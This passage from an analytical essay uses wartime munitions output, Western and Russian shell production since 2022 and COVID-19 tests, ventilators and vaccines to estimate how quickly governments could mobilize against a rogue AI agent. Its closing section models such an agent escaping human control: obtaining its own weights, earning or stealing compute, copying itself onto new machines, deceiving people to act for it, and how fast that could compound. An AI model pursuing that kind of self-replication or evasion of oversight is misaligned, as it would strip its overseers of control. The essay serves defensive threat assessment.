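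In some respects, though, a defence against AI could mobilize faster than America did. Roosevelt had to persuade a public that mostly wanted to stay out of the war, whereas a government under open attack would probably give its orders sooner. Copying software also takes far less time than forging tank armour. The 40 months are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit for a defence against AI. The American case is better evidence of what kinds of delay to expect than of how long they would last in total.

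Germany's experience suggests that even a country that chooses when to start a war needs years to reach full production. Knorr noted that German munitions output in 1939, after years of rearmament, was only a fifth of its 1944 level. American output in 1939 was about a seventieth of its 1944 level, which helps explain why Germany and Japan hoped to win early. Goldsmith found that each major country's munitions output at full mobilization was roughly proportional to its prewar industrial workforce multiplied by that workforce's productivity. Latent resources were thus a good guide to how much a country would eventually produce, but not to how much it had when the fighting began.

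## Estimating conversion time from artillery shell production since 2022

The war in Ukraine has been a similar test of modern industry. Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine has depended on shells from countries far richer than Russia. Yet for most of the war, Russia has probably made more shells than the United States, the European Union and Britain combined. In 2022 those three economies produced about $45 trillion worth of goods and services and Russia about $2.3 trillion, a ratio of about twenty to one. Adjusting for Russia's lower wages and prices reduces the ratio to about nine to one.

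### Shell output on the two sides

All the Russian figures below are estimates from the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia expands large-calibre ammunition production and stockpiles for potential future conflicts* (2026). They include mortar rounds, rockets and tank shells as well as shells for howitzers, the large guns that fire from behind the front line. The Western figures cover only 155 mm shells, which NATO's howitzers use.

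The European figure for 2022 comes from the European Court of Auditors' *EU defence policy in the spotlight* (2026). For 2025, the table uses a forecast by NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, from the Kyiv Independent's *Europe boosts artillery ammunition production sixfold in 2 years, NATO chief says* (2025). The 2026 figure is from the EU's defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, in Interfax-Ukraine's *Europe actively scales up 155mm shell production, continues supplies to Ukraine* (2026). The American figures are monthly rates multiplied by twelve.

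| Year | Russia, all artillery ammunition (estimates) | Europe, 155 mm shells | United States, 155 mm shells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.0 million | 0.3 to 0.4 million | 0.17 million |
| 2023 | 3.5 million | no reliable figure | 0.34 million |
| 2024 | 4.5 million | disputed, perhaps 0.5 to 1 million | 0.48 million |
| 2025 | 7.0 million | 2 million (rate expected by December) | 0.48 million |
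| Early 2026 | no estimate | over 2 million | 0.43 million |

According to the Estonian estimate, about 3.4 million of the rounds Russia made in 2025 were howitzer shells. Europe and the United States were making about 2.5 million a year by the end of 2025, so Russia made at least a third more. If howitzer shells made up the same share of Russian output in 2022, Russia made about half a million that year, roughly as many as Europe and the United States together. Russia therefore seems to have gained its lead during the war, while both sides were trying to expand production.

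Russia also had more shells to fire while its factories expanded. The Estonian service estimates that Russia began the war with up to 20 million rounds in storage and used most of them in the first two years. It has imported another 5 to 7 million from Iran and North Korea since 2023. Ukraine fired 6,000 to 8,000 shells a day in 2022, according to the European Court of Auditors. At that rate, a year of EU production would have lasted five to ten weeks.

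Russian shell output doubled about once a year between 2021 and 2025. American shell output doubled between 2022 and 2023 but has not doubled again. Both grew much more slowly than American tank production did in 1940 and 1941.

### The American programme

Before Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States made about 14,000 shells a month. The Army planned to reach 80,000 a month by 2025 (Shephard Media, *US Army is close to producing 80,000 155mm shells per month*), and the Pentagon later raised the goal to 100,000 (Defense Daily, *DoD On Track To Build 100,000 155mm Artillery Rounds Per Month*).

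| Monthly target | Due | Monthly output |
|---|---|---|
| 70,000 to 80,000 | end of 2024 | 40,000 |
| 100,000 | October 2025 | 40,000 in July 2025 |
| 100,000, postponed | mid-2026 | 36,000 in March 2026 |
| 140,000 (filling and assembly capacity only) | December 2027 | not yet due |

Officials remained optimistic until late in the programme. In June 2025 the Army's armaments chief expected it to run only a few months late (Defense One, *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year*, 2025). But the following month Minadeo (2025) reported in *Army's 155mm production rate stalls* that output had already been stuck at 40,000 for nearly a year. The March 2026 figure is lower still, either because output fell or because officials counted it differently.

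That figure comes from a July 2026 report by the Pentagon's inspector general, which Altman (2026) describes in detail in *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts*. Making a shell takes two main steps. One factory forges the steel body, and another fills it with explosive and assembles the shell. The inspectors named steel bodies as the limiting factor.

The worst failure was a new General Dynamics factory in Mesquite, Texas. It opened in May 2024, cost the Army $469 million and was supposed to make 30,000 shell bodies a month. By March 2026 it had not made one that met the Army's specifications. Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) reports that Scranton made 15,000 a month against a goal of 35,000, the Canadian factory made 10,000 against a goal of 15,000, and Wilkes-Barre met its goal by making 21,000.

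Together, these three factories made 46,000 shell bodies a month, 10,000 more than the number of finished shells. Filling and assembly may therefore also have limited production, and the Army had missed its capacity goal for that step. Even if all three factories met their targets, the total without Mesquite would be only 71,000.

The Army now plans to get 20,000 shell bodies a month from Mesquite and another 9,000 from suppliers that should be ready by December 2028, almost seven years after Russia invaded Ukraine.

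### The European Union's million shells

In March 2023, EU members promised to send Ukraine a million artillery rounds within twelve months by giving shells from their own stocks, buying more together and paying manufacturers to expand. By the end of January 2024 they had delivered 330,000, mostly from stocks, according to Euronews (2024). Eurasia Review's *EU Months Late On One Million Ammunition Target For Ukraine* reported that the EU's foreign policy chief, Josep Borrell, expected deliveries to reach 524,000 by the deadline, 52 percent of the promise.

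Borrell announced in November 2024 that EU members had delivered the full million, according to Bortoletto (2024). That was eight months after the deadline and twenty months after the promise. The European Court of Auditors notes that the total includes missiles as well as shells.

Many of the rounds already existed when the EU made its promise, so the twenty months do not measure how long European factories took to expand. Production figures for this period are also uncertain. In 2024 the European Commission put capacity at a million shells a year, but a group of journalists found that it had greatly overstated the increase, according to Brussels Signal (2024). Militarnyi's *EU Delivers 980,000 Out Of Promised 1 million Shells to Ukraine* reports that the official figure was about twice the real one.

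Borrell later admitted that when the EU made its promise, it did not know its real production capacity, which turned out to be lower than it had thought. A government might similarly overestimate how much compute it could redirect against a rogue agent, particularly if it had never tried to use that compute for defence.

### What held production back

Companies hesitate to build a factory that will last for decades if they have orders for only a few years. *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base* (Loidolt, 2025) describes how American munitions orders have repeatedly risen in wartime and collapsed afterwards, which makes manufacturers unwilling to pay for spare capacity.

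European governments made this worse by buying abroad. Between the invasion and June 2023, 78 percent of EU members' defence purchases came from outside the EU, according to the European Court of Auditors. Many governments bought elsewhere because European manufacturers had too little capacity and took too long to deliver. This was sensible for each buyer, but it denied European manufacturers orders that could have paid for expansion.

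The German manufacturer Rheinmetall broke ground on a large shell factory at Unterlüß in February 2024, two years after the invasion of Ukraine, and opened it in August 2025. Construction therefore took about 18 months, less time than had passed between the invasion and the start of construction. Kyiv Post reports that the factory should eventually make up to 350,000 shells a year.

**Explosives and propellant.** Besides a steel body, a shell needs an explosive filling and a propellant charge to fire it. Großwald's *Rheinmetall's Baltic Ammunition Arc* identifies explosives and propellant as Europe's main constraint. Europe has one major TNT producer, in Poland, and nitrocellulose, the main ingredient of propellant, is scarce worldwide. The same article projected that European output would reach 2.8 to 3 million shells a year by 2026, well above the figure Kubilius gave in February.

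Russia has a similar weakness. It needs concentrated nitric acid to make nitrocellulose, and the Estonian service says that nearly all of it comes from two chemical plants. A serious breakdown at either could interrupt ammunition production across the country, however many shell factories Russia has built. Cazalet (2026) argues more generally, in *Russia’s munitions race will be decided by the slowest layer*, that the slowest stage of production will determine how Russia fares.

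**Machine tools.** The Mesquite factory failed partly because the Army tried to save time on machinery. General Dynamics proposed adapting equipment designed for an older shell to make a newer one that is longer and heavier. Officials called the plan "high-risk, high-reward", but expected it to be faster than ordering the right machines because the equipment was already available. The Army agreed to buy three production lines without knowing whether the machinery would work, according to *Fiasco in the Factory* (Coburn, 2026).

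The gamble might have been reasonable if the Army had also ordered conventional machines as a backup. A defender who adapts an existing AI system to an unfamiliar task would take a similar risk, though software tests should reveal a failure much sooner.

**Skilled workers.** The European Court of Auditors reports that defence companies struggle to attract and keep qualified staff, and that citizenship rules and security checks limit whom they can hire. The clearest example is the Stinger anti-aircraft missile, which the United States had not bought for 18 years when Russia invaded Ukraine. Workers assemble Stingers by hand, and most of those who knew how had retired. Some electronic parts were no longer on sale, so engineers had to redesign them. The Pentagon ordered new missiles in May 2022, within 20 days of receiving the money, but did not expect any before mid-2026.

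Loidolt compared Stinger with three other missiles and found that prewar purchases explained which ones factories could make faster once the war began. Production of the advanced Patriot interceptor, which the Army had kept buying, doubled between 2022 and 2024. Production of the simpler Javelin anti-tank missile rose by only 14 percent, because its production lines had been barely active. Loidolt studied only four missiles and did not choose them at random. But the Pentagon had ordered replacements for Stinger and Javelin quickly, so slow contracting cannot explain most of the difference.

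### Slow capacity or limited will?

Perhaps Ukraine's supporters could have made far more shells and chose not to. They were not at war themselves, and none of the large ones ordered carmakers to switch to ammunition, as the United States did in 1942. They attempted only what Loidolt calls a surge, a temporary rise in production that leaves the civilian economy alone, rather than full mobilization. If this objection is right, their record is weak evidence of how fast they could respond to a threat to their own survival.

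Spending figures support the objection. The US Army spent $4.5 billion on producing 155 mm shells between February 2022 and September 2025 (Vandiver, 2026), less than 0.01 percent of American output over the period. By the Estonian estimate, Russia spent about 1 trillion roubles (10.6 billion euros) on artillery ammunition in 2025 alone, roughly half a percent of its output. The Russian figure covers more kinds of ammunition, but that explains only a small part of the difference. Harrison estimates that a country can devote at most 35 to 45 percent of its output to defence. Ukraine reached 37 percent in 2023, while the United States spent about 3 percent.

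Even when governments did spend money, they often failed to get weapons for it. Defence budgets in Europe and Canada grew by $90 billion in 2025, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *NATO presses to produce more weapons* (2026), but the alliance was still struggling to get enough weapons from industry. After an American mobilization exercise in 1982, the Pentagon concluded that a six-month surge would barely raise production because parts took too long to arrive and specialised equipment was scarce.

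Several kinds of evidence could separate the two explanations:

| Evidence | If will is the limit | If capacity is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Use of existing factories | they run below their maximum rate | they run day and night |
| Effect of larger orders | output soon rises | prices and waiting times rise |
| Time from a funded contract to output | short | long |
| Reason for cancelling an expansion | too few orders | too few materials, machines or workers |

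The time from contract to output was long for both Mesquite and Stinger, which indicates limited capacity. There is little public evidence on shells for the other tests, though Rheinmetall may soon provide some. In May 2026 its chief executive said it had raised output from about 70,000 shells a year to 1.1 million, according to the UK Defence Journal, although part of that growth came from buying a Spanish manufacturer. Großwald's *Signal No. 199 · Rheinmetall’s shell plan* (2026) reported that in November the company cut its planned output from 1.5 million to about one million. If the reason was a lack of orders, the cut would point to limited will or lower demand, and if it was a shortage of explosives, to limited capacity.

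*Ukraine Solved Its Artillery Problem* (Axe 2026) reports that Ukraine now needs only about a million shells a year and makes half of them itself. Its supporters therefore have less reason to hurry than they did in 2023, so low output is weaker evidence of slow factories in 2026 than it was then.

Russia is a useful comparison because its government had a much stronger motive. Its estimated output rose from 1 million rounds in 2022 to 3.5 million in 2023, mainly because it restarted idle factories. It then relied on new investment, and the next doubling took two years. The stronger motive seems to have helped most where there was idle capacity to restart.

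Will and capacity are also hard to separate because low spending in one decade leaves fewer factories and workers for the next. The American government was willing to pay for Stingers in 2022, but it had not been willing to for the previous 18 years. A defender who has to respond now is limited by the capacity those earlier decisions left, even if it is suddenly willing to spend more.

Both explanations are probably right, and their relative importance can be roughly judged from the Unterlüß factory. The two years before construction were mostly hesitation over orders and money, and building took the next 18 months. A government that feared for its survival could probably have shortened the hesitation much more than the construction. In the earlier example, an agent would have to double about every six weeks to match the mobilized defence within 18 months. If the defender also hesitated for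 two years, doubling every three months would be enough.

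## Estimating conversion time from the COVID-19 pandemic

Russian shell output doubled about once a year, so Ukraine's supporters could delay a month without facing a much larger problem. Governments responding to the coronavirus in 2020 had far less room for delay. They had to redirect laboratories, factories and money while infections multiplied, just as defenders would have to redirect resources while a rogue agent grew.

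Pellis and colleagues estimated a doubling time of three days for Europe, an average of national figures that ranged from 2.2 to 4.3 days. Most early publications had put the doubling time at five to seven days. In 30 days, an outbreak grows 32-fold if it doubles every six days and about a thousandfold if it doubles every three. Officials who relied on the early estimates thought they had about twice as much time as they did.

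### Four responses on one timeline

In the table, "warning" means the first clear sign that a country would need the product. "Intended scale" means the quantity officials aimed for, which was sometimes far more than patients turned out to need. The entry for tests is approximate because the United States had no national testing target. Most of the dates come from official reviews.

| Response | Warning | Decision | First output | Output at the intended scale |
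|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests (US) | 31 December 2019 | mid-January 2020 | early February, but most laboratories could not use the kits until 26 February or later | mid-March 2020 |
| Masks (UK production) | 7 February 2020 | proposed 12 March, begun in April | September 2020 for high-grade masks | winter of 2020–21 |
| Ventilators (UK) | 12 February 2020 | 13 March | about 200 by mid-April | 3 August 2020 |
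| Ventilators (US) | March 2020 | 27 March | by early May | about September 2020 |
| Vaccines (US) | 31 December 2019 | design in January, national programme on 15 May 2020 | 14 December 2020 | end of May 2021 (forecast) |

### Why most American laboratories could not test in February

Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and a laboratory can design a test from a genome without a sample of the virus. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, developed a test within weeks. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical products, authorised it on 4 February, one day after receiving the complete application.

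*FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies To Address the Need* (2022), a review by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, reports that the CDC supplied test kits to 115 laboratories. Each had to check that its kit worked before testing patients. By 10 February, ten public health laboratories had reported problems with one of the kit's four components, and two days later the number had risen to 26.

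The FDA assumed that dozens of other laboratories were testing normally. It learned from news reports that they were not, and on 21 February the CDC told it that only seven public health laboratories were using the test. The FDA did not authorise any other test until 29 February, so laboratories had no alternative.

Most of the affected laboratories could fix the test without new production by leaving out the faulty component, which was there to detect related coronaviruses in case the new one mutated. The CDC began considering workarounds on 15 February, but it had to show that the shorter test was accurate, and the FDA did not approve the change until 26 February. That was 16 days after the first reports of the problem, long enough for an outbreak that doubles every three days to grow about fortyfold.

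A second review by the same watchdog, *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), attributes the fault to a shortage of people and space. The laboratory in charge had two or three scientists and normally did research, not manufacturing. Its lead scientist asked for about 20 more people and got about 13, some of them part-time. The laboratory also needed synthetic viral material to check the test's accuracy, but outside manufacturers were busy with other orders for at least two weeks.

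The CDC therefore had one of its laboratories make both the viral material and the test chemicals, which it would normally have kept apart to prevent contamination. It also shipped kits before finishing its quality checks. An FDA official who visited the CDC concluded that contamination had caused the failure, although the CDC's analysis was inconclusive. If the official was right, trying to avoid a two-week wait caused a delay about as long and left laboratories with unusable kits.

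Meanwhile, the country had a good deal of latent testing capacity. Many laboratories could have applied to use tests of their own but did not know it. On 29 February the FDA let qualified laboratories start testing before it had reviewed their applications. Within a week, seven had told the FDA that they would do so, and the number rose to 65 by late March and 245 by 11 May. Contractors also began mass-producing the CDC's test and had released more than 10 million by the third week of March.

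Laboratories still had to carry out the released tests, but they ran short of other supplies in March and were completing only about 150,000 tests a day in early April.

The looser rules also let faulty products onto the market. From 16 March the FDA allowed companies to sell antibody tests, which look for signs of a past infection, without its authorisation. By the end of April, 164 antibody tests were on sale. Some proved unreliable, and the FDA tightened the rules on 4 May. A government that waived its checks on AI security tools during an emergency could expect a similar mix of useful and faulty tools.

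### Masks and ventilators that missed the peak

The World Health Organization warned on 7 February 2020 that the world was running short of masks and other protective equipment. Britain imported almost all of its supply. In *Module 5 Report*, a volume of the public inquiry into Britain's response, Hallett (2026) notes that many British manufacturers stopped work during the first lockdown, which left "a latent manufacturing capacity" that could be used to make medical equipment.

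Officials had no plan for making protective equipment in Britain. They first proposed it on 12 March 2020, but the programme did not properly begin until April. Five companies were delivering plastic aprons 25 days after the government formed the programme's team. High-grade masks, which have to fit closely and filter out fine particles, did not reach warehouses until September. Between December 2020 and February 2021, British manufacturers met 82 percent of the country's demand for protective equipment. The same programme, with the same authority, therefore had a conversion time of under a month for a simple product and about five months for a harder one.

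Imports were not quick enough either. Most of the government's orders arrived too late for the first wave, according to the National Audit Office's *The supply of personal protective equipment (PPE) during the COVID-19 pandemic*.

Ventilators, which help patients breathe or breathe for them, are even more complicated. On 12 February, British health officials estimated that they might need up to 59,000. The government did not decide to pursue every possible source until 13 March. Wired-Gov's *Government “lost a crucial month” in “underprepared, slow” ventilators response* reports that a parliamentary committee criticized the delay.

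On 16 March the prime minister asked British manufacturers to help, in what became the Ventilator Challenge. More than 5,000 responses arrived. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into how government increased the number of ventilators* (2020) gives the results at the mid-April peak:

| Source of ventilators | Available in mid-April 2020 |
|---|---|
| Machines the health service already had | about 9,100 |
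| Loans from the private sector | about 1,200 |
| New purchases | about 400 |
| Ventilator Challenge | about 200 |

Borrowing thus supplied twice as many extra machines as buying and manufacturing combined. Factories caught up later, and the Challenge had produced about 12,300 ventilators by the end of June. Its total output had therefore doubled about every 13 days since mid-April, which is fast for complex machinery, but infections had doubled more than four times in 13 days early in the outbreak.

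All four ventilator designs the government ordered were based on existing machines. Officials believed five new designs could have passed the regulator's tests with more time, but by then they had enough. They had paid for several designs at once because they could not know which would work. They expected to spend £113 million on designs, parts and factory capacity for ventilators they never bought. For a defender who needs a tool quickly, making more of a proven one is probably a better first choice than inventing a new one, though paying for both is a reasonable precaution.

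Hospitals never needed most of the new machines. In early March, planners estimated that in a reasonable worst case, 90,000 COVID-19 patients might need ventilators at once. At the April peak, English hospitals were using 2,849 ventilators for COVID-19 patients and had 2,938 free. By mid-September the government had sent out only about 2,150 of the ventilators it had acquired and was storing the rest as a reserve. At the higher peak in January 2021, about 4,000 patients in Britain were on ventilators.

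The American programme was larger and followed a similar course. The national stockpile had about 16,660 ventilators in March, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration cancels ventilator orders, saying stockpile is full* (2020). On 27 March President Trump invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government make companies put its orders first, to get ventilators from General Motors. The company had already been working with a ventilator maker for a week, so the order probably did not save much time.

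Under a U.S. government contract for 30,000 ventilators, General Motors was to deliver 6,132 by 1 June 2020 and the rest by the end of August (CollisionWeek, *U.S. Announces Contract with General Motors for 30,000 Ventilators*, 2020), but the first wave of American deaths peaked in April. A contract with Philips for 43,000 ventilators ran until the end of the year, according to MedTech Dive.

*HHS Did Not Fully Comply With Federal Requirements*, by the HHS Office of Inspector General, reports that the government signed ten contracts between 30 March and 28 May for about 198,000 ventilators, costing nearly $2.9 billion. Sources differ on how many arrived. The Sun Journal reported that manufacturers had delivered more than 94,000 to the stockpile, while officials told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, that nearly all of about 181,000 had arrived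 by September.

On either count, the output came too late for the first wave. By early summer, doctors were also using ventilators only for the sickest patients, and the government cancelled some orders. Defenders against an AI agent could likewise order a tool at the start that no longer suits the threat by the time it is delivered.

### Vaccines took two days to design and eleven months to authorise

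Moderna, an American biotechnology company, makes vaccines from messenger RNA, a molecule that carries instructions for building a protein. Moderna and government scientists chose the instructions for a coronavirus vaccine within two days of the genome's publication. The table gives dates for Moderna's vaccine up to its authorisation, then delivery dates for all coronavirus vaccines in the United States, beginning with Pfizer's, which the FDA authorised a week before Moderna's.

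| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 11 to 13 January 2020 | 2 days |
| Preparation for human trials | 13 January to 16 March | 9 weeks |
| Trials, up to the application | 16 March to 30 November | 37 weeks |
| Authorisation | 30 November to 18 December | 18 days |
| Mass delivery | 14 December to the end of May 2021 (forecast) | 24 weeks |

An AI system that could design a vaccine instantly would have saved two days. Most of the time went to testing whether the vaccine was safe and effective, and then to making and distributing enough of it.

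Even so, no previous vaccine had been developed so quickly. On 15 May 2020 the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between its health and defence departments. The goal was 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. The partnership supported six vaccines that used several technologies, so that the failure of one technology would not end the effort. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) explains how companies saved time.

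Earlier work accounted for part of the time saved. All six companies had experience with the technology behind their vaccine, and some used safety data from other vaccines of the same type instead of waiting for new animal studies. The companies also overlapped the stages of human trials. In 2020, one company took three weeks to review the results of a medium-sized trial before starting a large one, a step it said would normally take six months.

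The most expensive way to save time was to manufacture vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked. A company normally waits for trial results before it pays for large-scale production, because a failed vaccine leaves it with worthless stock. During the pandemic, the government took on much of this risk by paying for production or ordering doses in advance, so manufacturing and trials could go on at the same time.

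Companies had released 63.7 million doses by 31 January 2021, seven weeks after the first authorisation. They would have had very few by then if they had waited for authorisation before starting large-scale production. GAO does not estimate how many months the early start saved, but the saving was probably substantial because vaccine factories increase output gradually.

The government had committed about $13 billion to the programme by the end of 2020, a modest sum compared with the damage from the pandemic. By the end of March 2021, the FDA had authorised only three of the six vaccines, so some of the money had gone to products that Americans could not yet use. A company that waited for certainty would have avoided that waste but delivered later.

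Some delays remained despite early payment. Most vaccine factories were already busy before the pandemic, so companies had to build capacity or take it from other products. One manufacturer waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that had previously shipped within a week. By late March 2021, more than three months after the first injections, about 50 million Americans, roughly 15 percent of the population, were fully vaccinated. At that point the government expected to have enough doses for all adults by the end of May, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2021).

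Public vaccination against COVID-19 began 48 weeks after the virus's genome was published. If a defence against an AI agent took as long, the critical doubling time in the earlier worked example would be about 3.6 weeks. If it took as long as it did to produce enough doses for every adult, the critical doubling time would be about 5.4 weeks. Governments have since backed a 100 Days Mission to develop vaccines much faster.

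### Money arrived before the goods

On 27 March 2020, 16 days after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, the United States enacted the CARES Act, which provided more than $2 trillion in emergency aid. By the end of the year, it had committed the equivalent of less than 1 percent of that amount to Operation Warp Speed.

Much of the aid went to households and businesses that had lost income, and the money could help them as soon as it reached their bank accounts. Medical equipment took longer because somebody had to make it first. The CARES Act became law on the same day Trump issued his order to General Motors, but more than two months later the company was due to have delivered only a fifth of its ventilators.

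When governments bid against one another for scarce goods, their money raises prices before it raises output. Hallett reports that the export prices of Chinese protective equipment rose by 32 to 1,252 percent, depending on the product. The National Audit Office estimated that higher prices cost British taxpayers about £10 billion. Hallett also found that Britain wasted almost £10 billion of the £14.9 billion it spent on protective equipment. These two figures measure different things but may overlap, so adding them could count some of the same spending twice.

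British officials also had to work out which offers of ventilators were real. Many intermediaries claimed to have access to foreign ventilators, but only one of their offers led to a purchase. Suppliers usually insisted on payment in advance. The government spent about £2.2 million on 750 transport ventilators that doctors were not comfortable using in intensive care. Defenders trying to rent compute or hire security firms during an AI emergency would probably also have to tell real offers from false ones, and a rogue agent could make some of the false ones.

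### What a week's delay cost

Britain advised people to avoid unnecessary contact on 16 March 2020 and ordered a lockdown on 23 March. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* concludes that a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July. The BMA's *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds* notes that this is 48 percent of first-wave deaths.

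The figure comes from a model by Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London, which compared the epidemic under the actual lockdown with a simulation in which lockdown began on 16 March. Epidemiologists at Columbia University used a similar method for the United States in 2020. They estimated that starting the same restrictions one week earlier would have prevented 55 percent of the deaths recorded by 3 May, and starting them two weeks earlier would have prevented 83 percent.

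If an outbreak keeps doubling every three days, it grows fivefold in a week, so locking down a week earlier should prevent about 80 percent of deaths. The British estimate is lower, probably because many people were already keeping apart before the law required it, and growth had slowed by the last week before the lockdown.

Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson of Oxford object that the inquiry presented speculative modelling as historical fact, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. They are right that nobody can observe what an earlier lockdown would have done. The estimate also depends on the assumption that people would have obeyed a lockdown on 16 March as readily as they did a week later, when the danger was more obvious.

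UnHerd (2025) makes a further criticism, citing a review of many studies in which lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3 percent on average. If that is right, locking down a week earlier could hardly have halved deaths. But the review mainly measured what stricter legal orders added to milder measures and voluntary caution, whereas the Imperial model estimated the effect of an earlier fall in transmission. An earlier fall could have saved many lives even if legal orders contributed little because people would have stayed at home anyway.

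*The scale and dynamics of COVID-19 epidemics across Europe* also compared countries and found a strong association between when they locked down and how many people died. On average, European governments imposed lockdowns about nine days after the first death, long enough for daily deaths to grow tenfold. This evidence does not depend on Ferguson's model, although the countries differed in other ways. The figure of 23,000 is uncertain, but there is fairly strong evidence that an earlier fall in transmission would have saved many lives.

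### Measures that needed no conversion

If infections doubled every three days from a single case and nothing slowed them, their number would match the world's population in about 99 days. The first public vaccinations came 338 days after the virus's genome was published. No amount of government spending could have produced a vaccine in time to stop an epidemic that kept growing at its early rate.

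People could keep apart without waiting for factories to make anything or for trials to finish. The effect still took time to appear, because people already infected went on to fall ill and many infected others at home. In the Chinese province of Hubei, reported cases peaked about two weeks after the lockdown began. In Britain, hospital admissions peaked about three weeks after the lockdown began, when the Ventilator Challenge had produced only 200 machines. The slowdown in infections did far more than those machines to keep hospitals from running out of ventilators.

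Hospitals also gained time by repurposing existing resources. English hospitals had 12,600 beds ready for COVID-19 patients in mid-March and 53,700 a month later, according to the National Audit Office's *Readying the NHS and adult social care in England for COVID-19*. They freed the extra beds largely by discharging patients and postponing planned operations, which left other patients waiting for treatment.

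New Zealand made good use of the time it gained. It closed its borders and imposed a strict lockdown in March 2020, when it had few cases, and kept suppressing outbreaks until vaccines arrived. By the end of 2021, about 90 percent of people aged 12 and over were fully vaccinated, and the country had recorded only about 50 deaths from COVID-19. Its isolation made suppression much easier than in Europe, where people and goods constantly cross land borders.

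Distancing was expensive, and infections usually rose again when people resumed normal life. It gave countries time to develop vaccines but could not replace them. Similarly, defenders against a rogue agent could disconnect machines, revoke passwords and suspend compute rentals without building anything new. These steps might slow the agent while the defenders prepared a better defence, but only for as long as companies and the public could tolerate the disruption.

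## Estimating how fast a rogue agent could grow

Estimates of a rogue agent's doubling time have to come from the resources it would need, the spread of computer worms, and laboratory tests. Nobody has counts for a rogue agent like the case counts epidemiologists could use to estimate the coronavirus's doubling time in 2020.

### What an agent has to obtain

*RepliBench*, a set of tests for AI models from the UK government's AI Security Institute, identifies four abilities an agent needs to spread. The agent has to obtain its own weights (the billions of numbers that make up a trained model), get money or compute, install itself on new machines, and keep its access to them without coming back under human control.

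To do much beyond spreading, a rogue agent would also need people or machines to act for it in the physical world. It can write software and send email, but it would have to hire or deceive people to replace a failed chip or meet a landlord.

The scarcest of these sets the doubling time. An agent that can break into thousands of office computers gains little compute if none of them can run it, and an agent with plenty of money can grow only as fast as it finds people willing to rent it chips.

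An agent can pay for compute or steal it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for an agent that funds itself. Its expected income must at least cover its running costs, including failed attempts and payment fees. It must also start new copies faster than people shut them down, which is the removal-rate threshold again.

These conditions determine whether an agent grows, but not how fast. Suppose each copy saves its surplus until it can pay for another copy. Then

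doubling time = cost of starting a copy / weekly surplus per copy.

Qu and colleagues mention a system that costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 a week. If a new copy needs four weeks of running costs in advance, it costs $672 to start. An agent that earns twice its running costs would double every four weeks. One that earns ten times its costs would double about every three days, and one that earns 10 percent more than its costs would double every 40 weeks.

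There is little evidence about what an agent could earn. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. If it cost $168 a week to run, it would have kept $32 and needed 21 weeks to pay for a second copy. That copy would then have had to find readers for another 2,000 posts. They also cite a 2025 test in which leading agents completed about 2.5 percent of freelance projects to a professional standard. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that figure is probably much too low now. But honest companies can use the improved models to offer the same work without having to pay for hiding.

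An agent also has its own conversion time. It can't use stolen money until somebody accepts the money as payment, or a stolen chip until a working copy of the agent is on it. This delay is part of the doubling time, because new resources can't help the agent gain more until they work.

### The Slammer worm

Slammer, a worm that appeared shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003, spread faster than any other self-copying program on record. Moore, Paxson and colleagues found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) that it infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Their technical report, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), put its early doubling time at 8.5 seconds. The Code-Red worm of 2001 took 37 minutes to double.

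If the Slammer worm had kept doubling every 8.5 seconds from a single machine, it would have infected about 4.3 billion machines, the number of possible Internet addresses, in four and a half minutes. It stopped at roughly 75,000. Moore and colleagues counted 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour and considered this a lower bound.

That ceiling came from Slammer's method, which worked only on machines that ran a particular Microsoft database program and lacked a fix Microsoft had released months earlier. On the S-shaped curve from the earlier calculation, the worm would have reached 90 percent of 75,000 machines in under three minutes, but its own traffic slowed it. After about three minutes, the copies were sending more than 55 million probes per second, and parts of the network could carry no more.

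Within an hour, many sites were blocking Slammer's traffic, which was unusually easy to recognise. That was quick by human standards, but Moore and colleagues found that even the earliest blocks came long after the worm had infected almost every machine it could. They concluded that only automatic defences could limit a worm this fast.

Yet Slammer did nothing with its 75,000 machines except search for more to infect. As a side effect, the traffic from these searches disrupted some of Bank of America's cash machines and an emergency call centre near Seattle, and airlines cancelled some flights.

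Fast growth can do harm even without a plan, and Slammer could easily have been worse. Nicholas Weaver, one of the researchers, told reporters that a slightly larger version could have erased the hard drives of infected machines, according to SpaceDaily. Destroying things needs almost no conversion time, but building lasting power from captured machines is much harder, and nothing in Slammer's code could do it.

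### Why a large model spreads more slowly

The Slammer worm fit in a single network packet of 404 bytes. Current models are more than a hundred million times larger. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested models with between 27 billion and a trillion parameters, or weights. The table assumes two bytes per parameter for the small model and one for the large, and a connection that carries only the model.

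| | Slammer | 27-billion-parameter model | Trillion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 404 bytes | 54 gigabytes | 1,000 gigabytes |
| Copying time at 100 megabits per second | 0.03 milliseconds | 72 minutes | 22 hours |
| Copying time at 10 gigabits per second | under a microsecond | 43 seconds | 13 minutes |
| Needs | a server with one common program | one AI chip with 80 gigabytes of memory | at least 13 such chips |

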